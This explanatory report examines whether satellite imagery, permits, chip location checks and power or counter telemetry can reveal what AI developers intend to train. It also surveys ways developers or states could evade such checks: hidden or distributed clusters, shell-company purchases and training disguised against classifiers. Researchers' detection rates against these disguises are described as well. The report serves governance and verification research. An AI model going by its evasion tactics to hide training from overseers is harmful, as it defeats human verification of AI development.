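# Whether Compute Monitoring and Chip Telemetry Can Reveal What AI Developers Intend to Train

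## What it means to know a developer's training intentions

A developer's training intention is its plan for a training run, which covers the run's size and start date, the data and objective it will use, and the purpose of the finished model. Outsiders who want to learn this have mostly looked to hardware, because training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which take up space and draw power. Compute monitoring tracks those chips and the processing they do (the "compute"). Telemetry consists of readings of a chip's physical state and activity, such as its power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Both can give a fair picture of what a developer is able to do, but it is much less clear how much they reveal about what it intends to do.

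If a cluster of 100,000 AI chips runs at full load for three weeks, a trustworthy power meter can show a verifier (whoever checks a developer's claims, such as a regulator, an auditor, a cloud provider or another state) that nearly every chip is busy. The developer might be training its next flagship model, running last year's model for millions of customers, giving an existing model extra practice at finding software flaws, or trying out several hundred small experiments. The total power use is consistent with all four, though finer readings may distinguish some of them.

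The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the United Nations, lists tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors among the devices that operators could fit to existing data centres, but says these cannot attest to anything internal to the computation. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think that a state working alone can use satellite imagery and intelligence operations to make out the "broad shape" of another state's activities, such as its investment in chips and power. Learning in detail what those chips compute requires the other state's cooperation. With that cooperation, they expect that a few years of serious work could make rules about data-centre computations checkable. Even then, checking those rules would mostly reveal what chips have already run, rather than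 what a developer plans to run.

### Capability, activity and intention

Capability is what the hardware permits. Activity is what the hardware is running, or has run. Intention is what the developer plans to run, and why. Evidence about one of these is often weak evidence about the others, so it helps to break the subject into five questions:

- What could the developer train? This is about capability, and the answer is a ceiling.
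- Is it training now? This is about present activity, as against running a finished model or doing something unrelated to AI.
- What has it trained, and on what? This is about past activity, including the data.
- What is the training for? This is about the intention behind a run that is under way or finished.
- What will it train next? This is about intentions for runs that don't exist yet.

A developer without access to enough chips cannot carry out a very large training run, but having enough chips reveals almost nothing about what it intends to train. Even the estimate of the largest run it could carry out is only as reliable as the chip count, which may miss rented capacity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that developers can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction.

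Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had planned to start the main training run for its next model in November 2026. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the run would wait until January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The reasons he gave were security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend), not a shortage of hardware. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reports that the delay covered only that run and did not affect the company's other research. The decision changed what Anthropic would train next, but not what it could train. Anthropic may well have been training throughout, because smaller jobs can keep chips busy. Outsiders learned of the change in plans because Amodei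 published an essay.

### How a developer makes a model

A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Making one happens in stages.

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and other data, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The standard score is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Researchers call this average the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower value means better predictions.

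A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token, so a model with *N* weights trained on *D* tokens takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP, and so does a model four times as large trained on a quarter of the data. The total alone doesn't distinguish these two models or show what the tokens were about.

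Fine-tuning follows: more training, on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions or a law firm's documents. In reinforcement learning the model generates attempts at a task, something scores the attempts, and the software updates the weights towards higher scores. The score is the reward. Last comes inference, which is running the trained model to produce outputs without changing its weights. When a customer asks a chatbot a question, that is inference. (So is the part of reinforcement learning in which the model writes out its attempts, which makes the border between the two less tidy than the definitions suggest.)

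Four decisions largely determine a training run's purpose: the data, the objective or reward, the amount of compute, and the intended use. The pre-training objective is nearly useless for inferring purpose, because almost every developer trains models to predict the next token. Data is more informative, since a corpus heavy in protein sequences or exploit code suggests which capabilities the developer wants. The reward is more informative still, because the developer has to specify what counts as success. The amount of compute indicates the project's scale but little about its purpose. The intended use may not appear anywhere in the run. A model rewarded for finding software flaws can go to a team that repairs them or a team that exploits them, and the code, data and weights could be identical in both cases.

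The later stages of training also matter to a verifier because much of a developer's progress may come from them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds that modern AI mostly rests on training one very large predictor, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then bring out what it can do, as reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI published its pre-training scores along with this argument, but the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that they moved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. He infers that almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pre-training, and that pre-training began to improve again only with GPT-5.3. This is one commentator's interpretation of one company's graph, and he grants that OpenAI used little held-out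 data to measure the scores. If he is roughly right, an outsider who watched only for giant pre-training runs would have missed most of what OpenAI was doing in those years.

### Plans and motives

"Intention" can mean two rather different things. One is a plan, which in a large company leaves documents such as a budget request, a reservation of chips, a contract for data, a file of settings or a schedule. A plan also affects who works on what. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that when Anthropic put off its training run, it had already moved dozens of technical staff out of reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference, and was moving more than 100 others into safety and security work. Somebody with access to the company's records could check the announced delay against those transfers.

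The other is a motive, the reason for wanting the model. A motive may leave no document, and it may differ from one executive to the next or from what the company tells its investors. A verifier can check a plan against a run step by step to find a mismatch, but there is no similar procedure for a motive, so people who took part in the decision are likely to matter as sources.

Plans also change. Epoch AI, a research organisation, thinks the time between planning a new model and deploying it is getting longer. Its paper *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors would rather increase compute tenfold at a time than pay for a thousandfold increase at once, so that they can look at the returns before deciding whether to continue. If developers work like this, they have a fairly firm intention about the next step and conditional intentions about everything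 after it. Anthropic's January date is conditional in the same way, since Amodei said he would extend the delay if safety progress did not satisfy the company by then. A verifier with perfect access in December 2026 could have learned this condition but not the start date, because nobody had settled on one.

Developers themselves don't fully know what they will get from a training run. They can aim for a certain pre-training loss and budget the compute for it. Pachocki expects further "transformative" capabilities to appear as models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but he says he doesn't know what those capabilities will be. A developer can honestly declare its plan for a run without knowing that the model will be good at, say, attacking computer networks, so even perfect knowledge of the developer's intentions would not warn anyone of that capability.

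### Who wants to know

A regulator may want to know what a developer intends to train because the law it enforces applies above a compute threshold, a set number of FLOP used in training. Such a threshold is appealing because compute is countable and roughly tracks how capable a model will be, and because a developer can estimate it before a run starts. Anthropic has proposed one for the United States. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and that either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

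A regulator in this position cares about plans because a developer could cross the threshold within days of starting a run. Suppose that each chip in the 100,000-chip cluster can do 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak, and that a training run gets 40% of that. The cluster then delivers 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and passes 10^25 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, a little under three days. The developer can do this for as long as the cluster exists, and a regulator that waits to detect the run has less than three days to act. To step in before the run starts, the regulator has to find out what the developer plans, whether through a legal duty to notify or in some other way.

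*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements, including risk assessment, outside testing and speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model, as Mathur reports, and regulators could block internal training as well as commercial release.

Compute thresholds are imprecise, and Anthropic proposes to review its criteria every year and eventually to replace raw compute with measures of capability, because the compute that a dangerous model needs will probably fall. Pachocki's alternative, published on 22 November 2026, is a common limit "based on perplexity and other measurements" that developers would commit not to cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed it, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits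 tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Davidmanheim (2026) objected that Anthropic's models cut text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. If a model's total loss on a passage is 100 units, its loss per token is 1.0 over 100 tokens and 0.77 over 130, even though it predicts the passage equally well. Such a limit would also be difficult to enforce in advance, because the loss is a result of training and a verifier could only check a forecast of it before the run.

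Cloud providers can play a role in monitoring because many developers rent their chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before it trains a highly capable model, and the provider checks that notice before granting access to large-scale compute. The provider knows how many chips the customer has ordered and for how long, but this is weak evidence of whether the notice was candid about the developer's intention. That question is separate from whether the developer's activity matches the notice. A developer that owns its data centres has no provider to check its notice.

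States are the third interested party. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI systems take over more of AI research. The statement, reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, gives three reasons: companies believe that they may be close to automating AI research, society may need the option to gain time, and competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone.

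The signatories did not ask for a pause, and they don't agree on much beyond the request. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes personal comments from Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who doesn't know what form the tools should take, and Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good. Sawyer signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. Still, the argument from competition leads fairly directly to verification, because a rival has little reason to trust a promise to train less next year if it cannot tell whether the promise is being kept. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made this point about the companies' own temporary slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing".

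Governments have since taken small steps. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims as exchanging methods for testing models, keeping human judgment in command and setting up a channel for alerts about serious incidents, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. None of these aims is a limit on training. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban "superintelligent" AI outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). To enforce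 such a ban before anyone has built a superintelligent system, officials would have to judge what a developer is trying to build.

How much a verifier needs to know about intentions depends on what the limit restricts. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives two examples of possible limits, one on the compute that companies have and one on their use of AI to automate AI research. To check a cap on compute, a verifier needs to know little beyond a developer's capability and activity. A cap on automated research restricts a purpose, so the verifier also needs to know what the work is for. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours a ceiling on risk enforced by outside assessors, and acknowledges that the assessors would have to classify the interactions in which AI systems are automating AI research. That could be hard to do from the outside, because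 when an engineer asks a model to make a block of code run faster, the chips do much the same work whether the code belongs to a billing system or to the training software for the next model.

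## What chip stocks, power supply and construction show

Before a developer can start a large training run, somebody has to buy the chips, secure a power supply and put up a building. This takes many months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The work leaves traces in public records and on the landscape, so outsiders can often estimate a developer's capacity, and therefore what it could train, before it has used any of that capacity.

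### Finding and measuring a data centre

A modern AI data centre has features visible from above that distinguish it from a warehouse: rows of cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the building, a line of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers look for these features in satellite images after a news story or company announcement has pointed them to an area. Permits supply some details that the images don't show. Backup generators burn diesel, so the builder normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application may give the number of generators, their capacity, the owner and the number of planned buildings.

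Cooling equipment is the most useful thing to measure, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, estimates the capacity of each from its type, size and number of fans, and divides the total by an allowance for heat from other equipment. The result is the IT power, the electricity available to the computing hardware. Epoch AI then divides this by the power needed per chip, including the chip's share of the surrounding server, to get the number of chips. For example, if a chip needs 1,000 watts and the surrounding hardware multiplies that by 1.74 (Epoch AI's factor for chips that Nvidia doesn't make), 174 megawatts (MW) can power 100,000 chips. When the chip type is undisclosed, Epoch AI infers it from its estimates of which chips the owner has been acquiring.

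Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity of two sites, and its estimates were almost exactly right. For other sites, it could compare its cooling model only with another estimate, and the model gave between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had already tuned the model to these reference figures, so the agreement is partly a result of the tuning. Overall, it judges that an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The error can be larger if an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI first estimated an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

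Requests for grid power can reveal an expansion early. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data-centre projects, cites a May 2025 document from the Memphis utility showing that Elon Musk's xAI was receiving 150 MW at its first Memphis data centre and had asked for another 150 MW. Utility records are less useful when a company generates its own electricity, as xAI did for its second Memphis site by installing gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi.

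Permits and grid requests show that a company intends to have a certain capacity by a certain date. These plans often slip or grow. Microsoft paused work on the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025, yet Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that Fairwater will be the biggest site it tracks by 2028, at about 2,263 MW.

### Colossus 2

The second Memphis site, Colossus 2, belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts its IT power at 946 MW, its cost at $35.8 billion and its computing capacity at 1.11 million "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to match the site's peak speed. The site's chips are newer and faster than the H100, so it holds fewer of them, probably around 440,000. By late November 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first among known AI data centres for computing capacity and second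 for power, behind the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses.

The capacity grew in steps that outsiders could follow. Epoch AI estimates that it reached 239 MW in October 2025, 490 MW in April 2026 and its present 946 MW in June, and expects 1,531 MW in early 2027. The June figure draws on SpaceX's pre-IPO filing, which lists the chips and power of each phase. The visible cooling equipment could support about 850 MW and the power supply about 900 MW, both fairly close to the June estimate.

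This kind of evidence can also contradict a company's claims. In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, but 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images published by Epoch AI's researchers showed only about 350 MW of cooling.

Observers can't tell from the buildings who uses them. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, the coding-tool company Cursor, and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2, with Anthropic's use due to begin in June 2026. An observer who followed construction through 2025 could have forecast the site's capacity fairly well and still assumed that SpaceXAI wanted all of it for its own models. Rental deals between developers and data-centre owners are often secret, and Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it or how much capacity each tenant has.

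### From chips to training compute

A chip count becomes an estimate of the largest possible training run through a short formula:

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

The peak FLOP/s is the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed that training achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. If the same cluster of 100,000 chips has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and runs at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, it performs 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000, or about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 30 times the 10^25 FLOP threshold that Anthropic has proposed for US rules.

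Because the formula is a product, the answer changes in proportion to each input:

| Change to the example | Training FLOP |
|---|---|
| No change | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 50,000 chips instead of 100,000 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s instead of 10^15 | 6.2 × 10^26 |
| 15% utilisation instead of 40% | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 10% utilisation instead of 40% | 7.8 × 10^25 |
| 30 days instead of 90 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
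| 180 days instead of 90 | 6.2 × 10^26 |

All of these changes are realistic. An H100's peak speed roughly doubles with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, and satellite images can't show which format a developer uses. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training on a slightly restricted version of the H100. It assumes less for reinforcement learning, because the model is generating attempts for much of that stage. The 10% in the table is within the paper's ranges.

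Hardware evidence therefore constrains chip count and peak speed much better than training time and utilisation. The developer decides how long to train, and utilisation depends on its software and the kind of training. The uncertainty can be considerable even after a model is public. When Epoch AI estimated the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, it allowed for 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, which gives a range of 3.6 million to 16.5 million chip-days.

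The formula implies that the whole Colossus 2 site, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, could perform about 6.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. It would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over three hours.

### Why the answer is a ceiling

These totals apply only if every chip works on one model for the whole period. Over its 90 days, the example cluster could instead serve customers or run about 300 experiments of 10^24 FLOP each.

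Developers' past spending gives some idea of how they use their chips. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and about $2 billion on inference. Only around $500 million, or roughly 7% of the combined total, went to final training runs, which directly produced the models OpenAI released. The rest of the $5 billion went to experiments, synthetic data generation, basic research and unreleased models. Anyone who assumed that the whole research budget went to final training runs would have overestimated spending on them tenfold.

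The 2024 figures come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors that September, so they include projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years. The split is in dollars, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so final runs probably accounted for a larger share of the FLOP than of the money.

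Denain and Wu checked whether OpenAI was unusual by doing the same calculation for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The sample is small, and MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, but all three companies spent most of this money on things other than final runs.

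More recent estimates suggest that inference has taken a larger share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) concludes that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, though it doesn't separate final training runs from experiments. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on inference that year.

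More chips don't reliably mean a bigger training run either. OpenAI's research compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in 2025, used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did. An outsider who extrapolated from OpenAI's chip purchases would have predicted the opposite. OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. This is good evidence that it wants far more capacity, but it doesn't reliably indicate how large its next run will be.

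Some of the capacity counted in a developer's total may not be available for training. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run other companies' models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a model's developer may be unable to switch those chips to research.

### What the network between chips suggests

The links between chips, buildings and sites are better evidence of intended use than a building's size. In ordinary large-scale training, groups of chips process different parts of each batch of data and must combine their results before the next step. For a model with 100 billion weights stored at two bytes each, one update is about 200 gigabytes, while a chatbot's answer of a thousand tokens is a few kilobytes. A company that pays for very fast links between two data centres may well want to train one model across both. A site with low-bandwidth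 external connections looks better suited to serving users.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests turning this difference into a rule. Chips would be placed in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and only enough outside bandwidth to carry text. The groups could then run models for customers but could not efficiently train a large one together. Inspectors would need physical access to the site but not access to the developer's code.

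Distributed training, which spreads one run over separate sites, makes it harder to infer a site's purpose from its network. If sites exchange results every hundred training steps instead of every step, the average traffic between them falls a hundredfold, and a modest link may be enough. This kind of training is already in use. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, called SpaceXAI's first Memphis site the largest single coherent training cluster but made an exception for Google, because it was already so good at training across several data centres. Reinforcement learning makes the inference harder still, because a poorly connected site can generate a model's attempts at tasks for use in training at another site.

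Scher and Thiergart add that a limit on training would change where training happens. Without restrictions, developers have good reason to do large runs at a few large, well-connected sites. Under an agreement that banned such runs, a developer breaking the ban would probably spread the work over many small sites. Network design, though fairly good evidence about a developer with nothing to hide, is therefore much weaker evidence about one that expects inspectors.

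### Checking where chips are

A verifier can also try to track the chips themselves. One technique uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known location sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the area. The main weakness, as Scher and Thiergart point out, is that anyone who extracts the key can have another machine answer in the chip's place.

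*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers of the technique have demonstrated it on H100s. Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, uses server telemetry and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use it (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool covers a little over 100,000 chips so far, about a quarter of the number at Colossus 2. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for customers who don't comply.

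The Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced chips that American companies export. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China. As drafted, it would allow these checks to be done through facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

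In early December 2026 the act was close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet released the final text of this one.

The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do it but never put this in writing. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that location features would give attackers a new way into the chips. Supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund reply in *The Chip Security Act* that the act forbids backdoors and kill switches. But the clause they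 quote only prevents anyone from reading the act as requiring features such as a kill switch.

The Chip Security Act would mainly help a verifier interested in training count the chips in each foreign country. It would not show who is using them. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. A rented chip in Malaysia passes a location check regardless of who the tenant is. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version would also have the Commerce Department study additional mechanisms within a year, including ways to verify what chips are running.

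### Clusters that nobody declared

A developer or a state could also have entire clusters that are missing from every count. Epoch AI estimates that its public database covers about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. Most of the gap has innocent causes, such as small sites and missing permits, but it is large enough that someone could also hide clusters in it.

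*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ways a state can search for another's undeclared data centres without that state's cooperation, and a way to defeat each. Satellites can detect heat, but the builder can put the data centre underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. Unusual electricity use may reveal a site, unless it is inside a power plant. Customs records can show a surge in chip imports, but a country can avoid this by making its own chips or using old ones. Banks can flag large purchases, but a buyer can route them through shell companies.

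Very large sites would still be hard to conceal. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses images and public documents to estimate the size of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Smaller sites are the greater worry. Scher and Thiergart give a 5,000-chip site as an example of one that could contribute to a covert distributed run. At 10^15 FLOP/s each and 40% utilisation, 5,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP on their own in 58 days. Even if they needed as much power per chip as those in Colossus 2, they would use only about 11 MW, and Epoch AI's ranking mostly leaves out sites below 100 MW.

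Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifiers should focus more on tracking chips than on searching for buildings, because distributed training lets developers use many unremarkable buildings in place of one large one, while very few factories can make advanced chips. Verifiers would record new chips as they leave the factory, find existing ones through declarations and inspections, and then monitor them with cameras or location checks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

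The case for tracking chips seems sound, but it depends on catching them early, and the record there is mixed. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a think-tank paper, relays an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips. If that is true, a narrow supply chain did not prevent a very large leak. The chips already in use are also a problem because they are spread so widely. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, so an inventory of their data centres alone would probably miss most of it.

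## What chip telemetry shows about a running workload

The number of chips a developer has limits what it could train. To learn whether it is training now, a verifier needs readings from the chips while they run. In 2026, several research groups tested how much these readings reveal. They could usually distinguish training from other workloads for ordinary jobs on a few chips. Their results were weaker for disguised jobs, and no test used a real cluster as large as those of leading developers.

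### Why training leaves a physical trace

When a model processes a token, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so this "forward pass" takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token. Inference needs only the forward pass. Training adds a "backward pass", which calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the loss. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, which brings the total to the 6 FLOP in the rule of thumb for training compute. The software then changes the weights in a step called the optimizer update, which adds little to the total because it happens once per batch rather than once per token. For a model with 100 billion weights, each token takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP in inference and 6 × 10^11 in training.

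Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that training is hard to hide because it uses about three times as much energy per token as inference, and a developer can only move that energy around or train less. The per-token comparison is correct, but a power meter doesn't measure tokens, and a chip running inference on three times as many tokens does the same amount of arithmetic as one that is training.

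The level of power draw is a poor guide to whether a server is training a model. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured a server with eight H100 GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of chip most AI developers use). The server drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts while training a language model with 13 billion weights, and 7.97 kilowatts during a stress test that repeatedly multiplied matrices without training anything. It drew only 4.68 kilowatts while training an image classifier on small batches. The balance between arithmetic and memory traffic doesn't reliably distinguish training from other work either. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 ways of running a model on an H100 without training it, and in 101 of them this balance fell inside the range typical of training.

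The order of events is more distinctive. Training repeats the same cycle of forward pass, backward pass and update, often about once a second. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current flowing into a single chip and found that the update stands out most. During an update, the chip mostly reads and writes memory, so its arithmetic units do less work and the current briefly dips.

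Inference has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which is heavy on arithmetic and looks a lot like the forward pass of training. In the second, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. The chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for each token, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. A method that distinguishes training from decode may still fail to distinguish training from prefill.

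### Reading the chip's own counters

Nvidia's chips already report on their own condition through a standard software interface. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of its counters once a second: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in and out. These counters contain no code, weights or training data, and reading them doesn't measurably slow the job. (A more detailed profiling tool, which an earlier study used to identify inference jobs, slows them at least thirteenfold.)

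The two researchers collected 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 trained a model, 352 ran one, and 185 did something else, such as simulating physics, mining cryptocurrency or sitting idle. Nearly half of the training runs were disguised as other work. The researchers cut the readings into overlapping 30-second windows and computed 166 statistics for each, including averages, variation and signs of a repeating cycle. They used these to train a random forest, a program that builds several hundred decision trees from labelled examples and combines their predictions. They held back entire runs for the test, so no run appeared in both the training and test data.

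The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It flagged 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. When Rahman and Tajdari left one chip model out of the training data and tested on it, accuracy on undisguised jobs was still at least 99.4%. This depended on having data from a variety of chips, since a classifier trained on one consumer chip was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips.

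The researchers tested the classifier against attempts to hide training over five rounds, acting as both evader and verifier. In each round they devised new disguises, measured how many got past the classifier, and then gave it examples to learn from. After learning from a family of disguises, it caught every run of that kind, but a real verifier would only have examples of disguises it had already thought of or caught. Holding back one family at a time is a better test of how the classifier handles unfamiliar disguises. Across the 20 families, it then detected 92.2% on average, and five families fell below 90%. The lowest score, 43%, came from the last round, in which the evader could study the previous version of the classifier. The other family from that round scored 87%.

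Rahman and Tajdari call this last case a disaster scenario and conclude that defenders have the advantage overall. They have some grounds for this, since their four disguises for jobs spread over several chips were detected at least 99.6% of the time, and nobody trains a frontier model on one chip. But their evaders used only standard training software, and a well-funded developer could write its own low-level code.

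### Measuring the current from outside

Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 from outside the chip, using a probe clamped around its power cables. They sampled it about 10 million times a second, in five-second recordings. Their 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 openly available language models, each running inference and three kinds of training, plus 25 jobs unrelated to AI. A classifier similar to Rahman and Tajdari's distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on language models that weren't in its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have scored 55%.

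Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three, and for three of the four it detected the new disguise at least 99% of the time. For the hardest disguise, the detection rate was between 48% and 88%, or 30% to 74% if the classifier had seen no disguised training. An extra rule that looks for the dip of the optimizer update raised the rate to at least 98%. They designed this rule after seeing which disguise was hardest to detect, so that figure isn't a fair measure of how well they would detect a new one. Disguise also cut training speed by 28% to 69% on the four models for which they give figures.

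The inference recordings cover only prompt reading and leave out decode, the text-generating stage where a chip serving chatbot users spends much of its time. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) later tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on new recordings from an H200. The version hardened against disguises flagged every window of ordinary prompt reading as training. The other version flagged only 2.4% of those windows, but it completely missed one run that combined training with inference. The test was harsh because Kimpson's model, at 168 million weights, was far smaller than theirs and his equipment differed. A verifier would face the same difficulty whenever a developer introduced a kind of job that the classifier's examples didn't cover.

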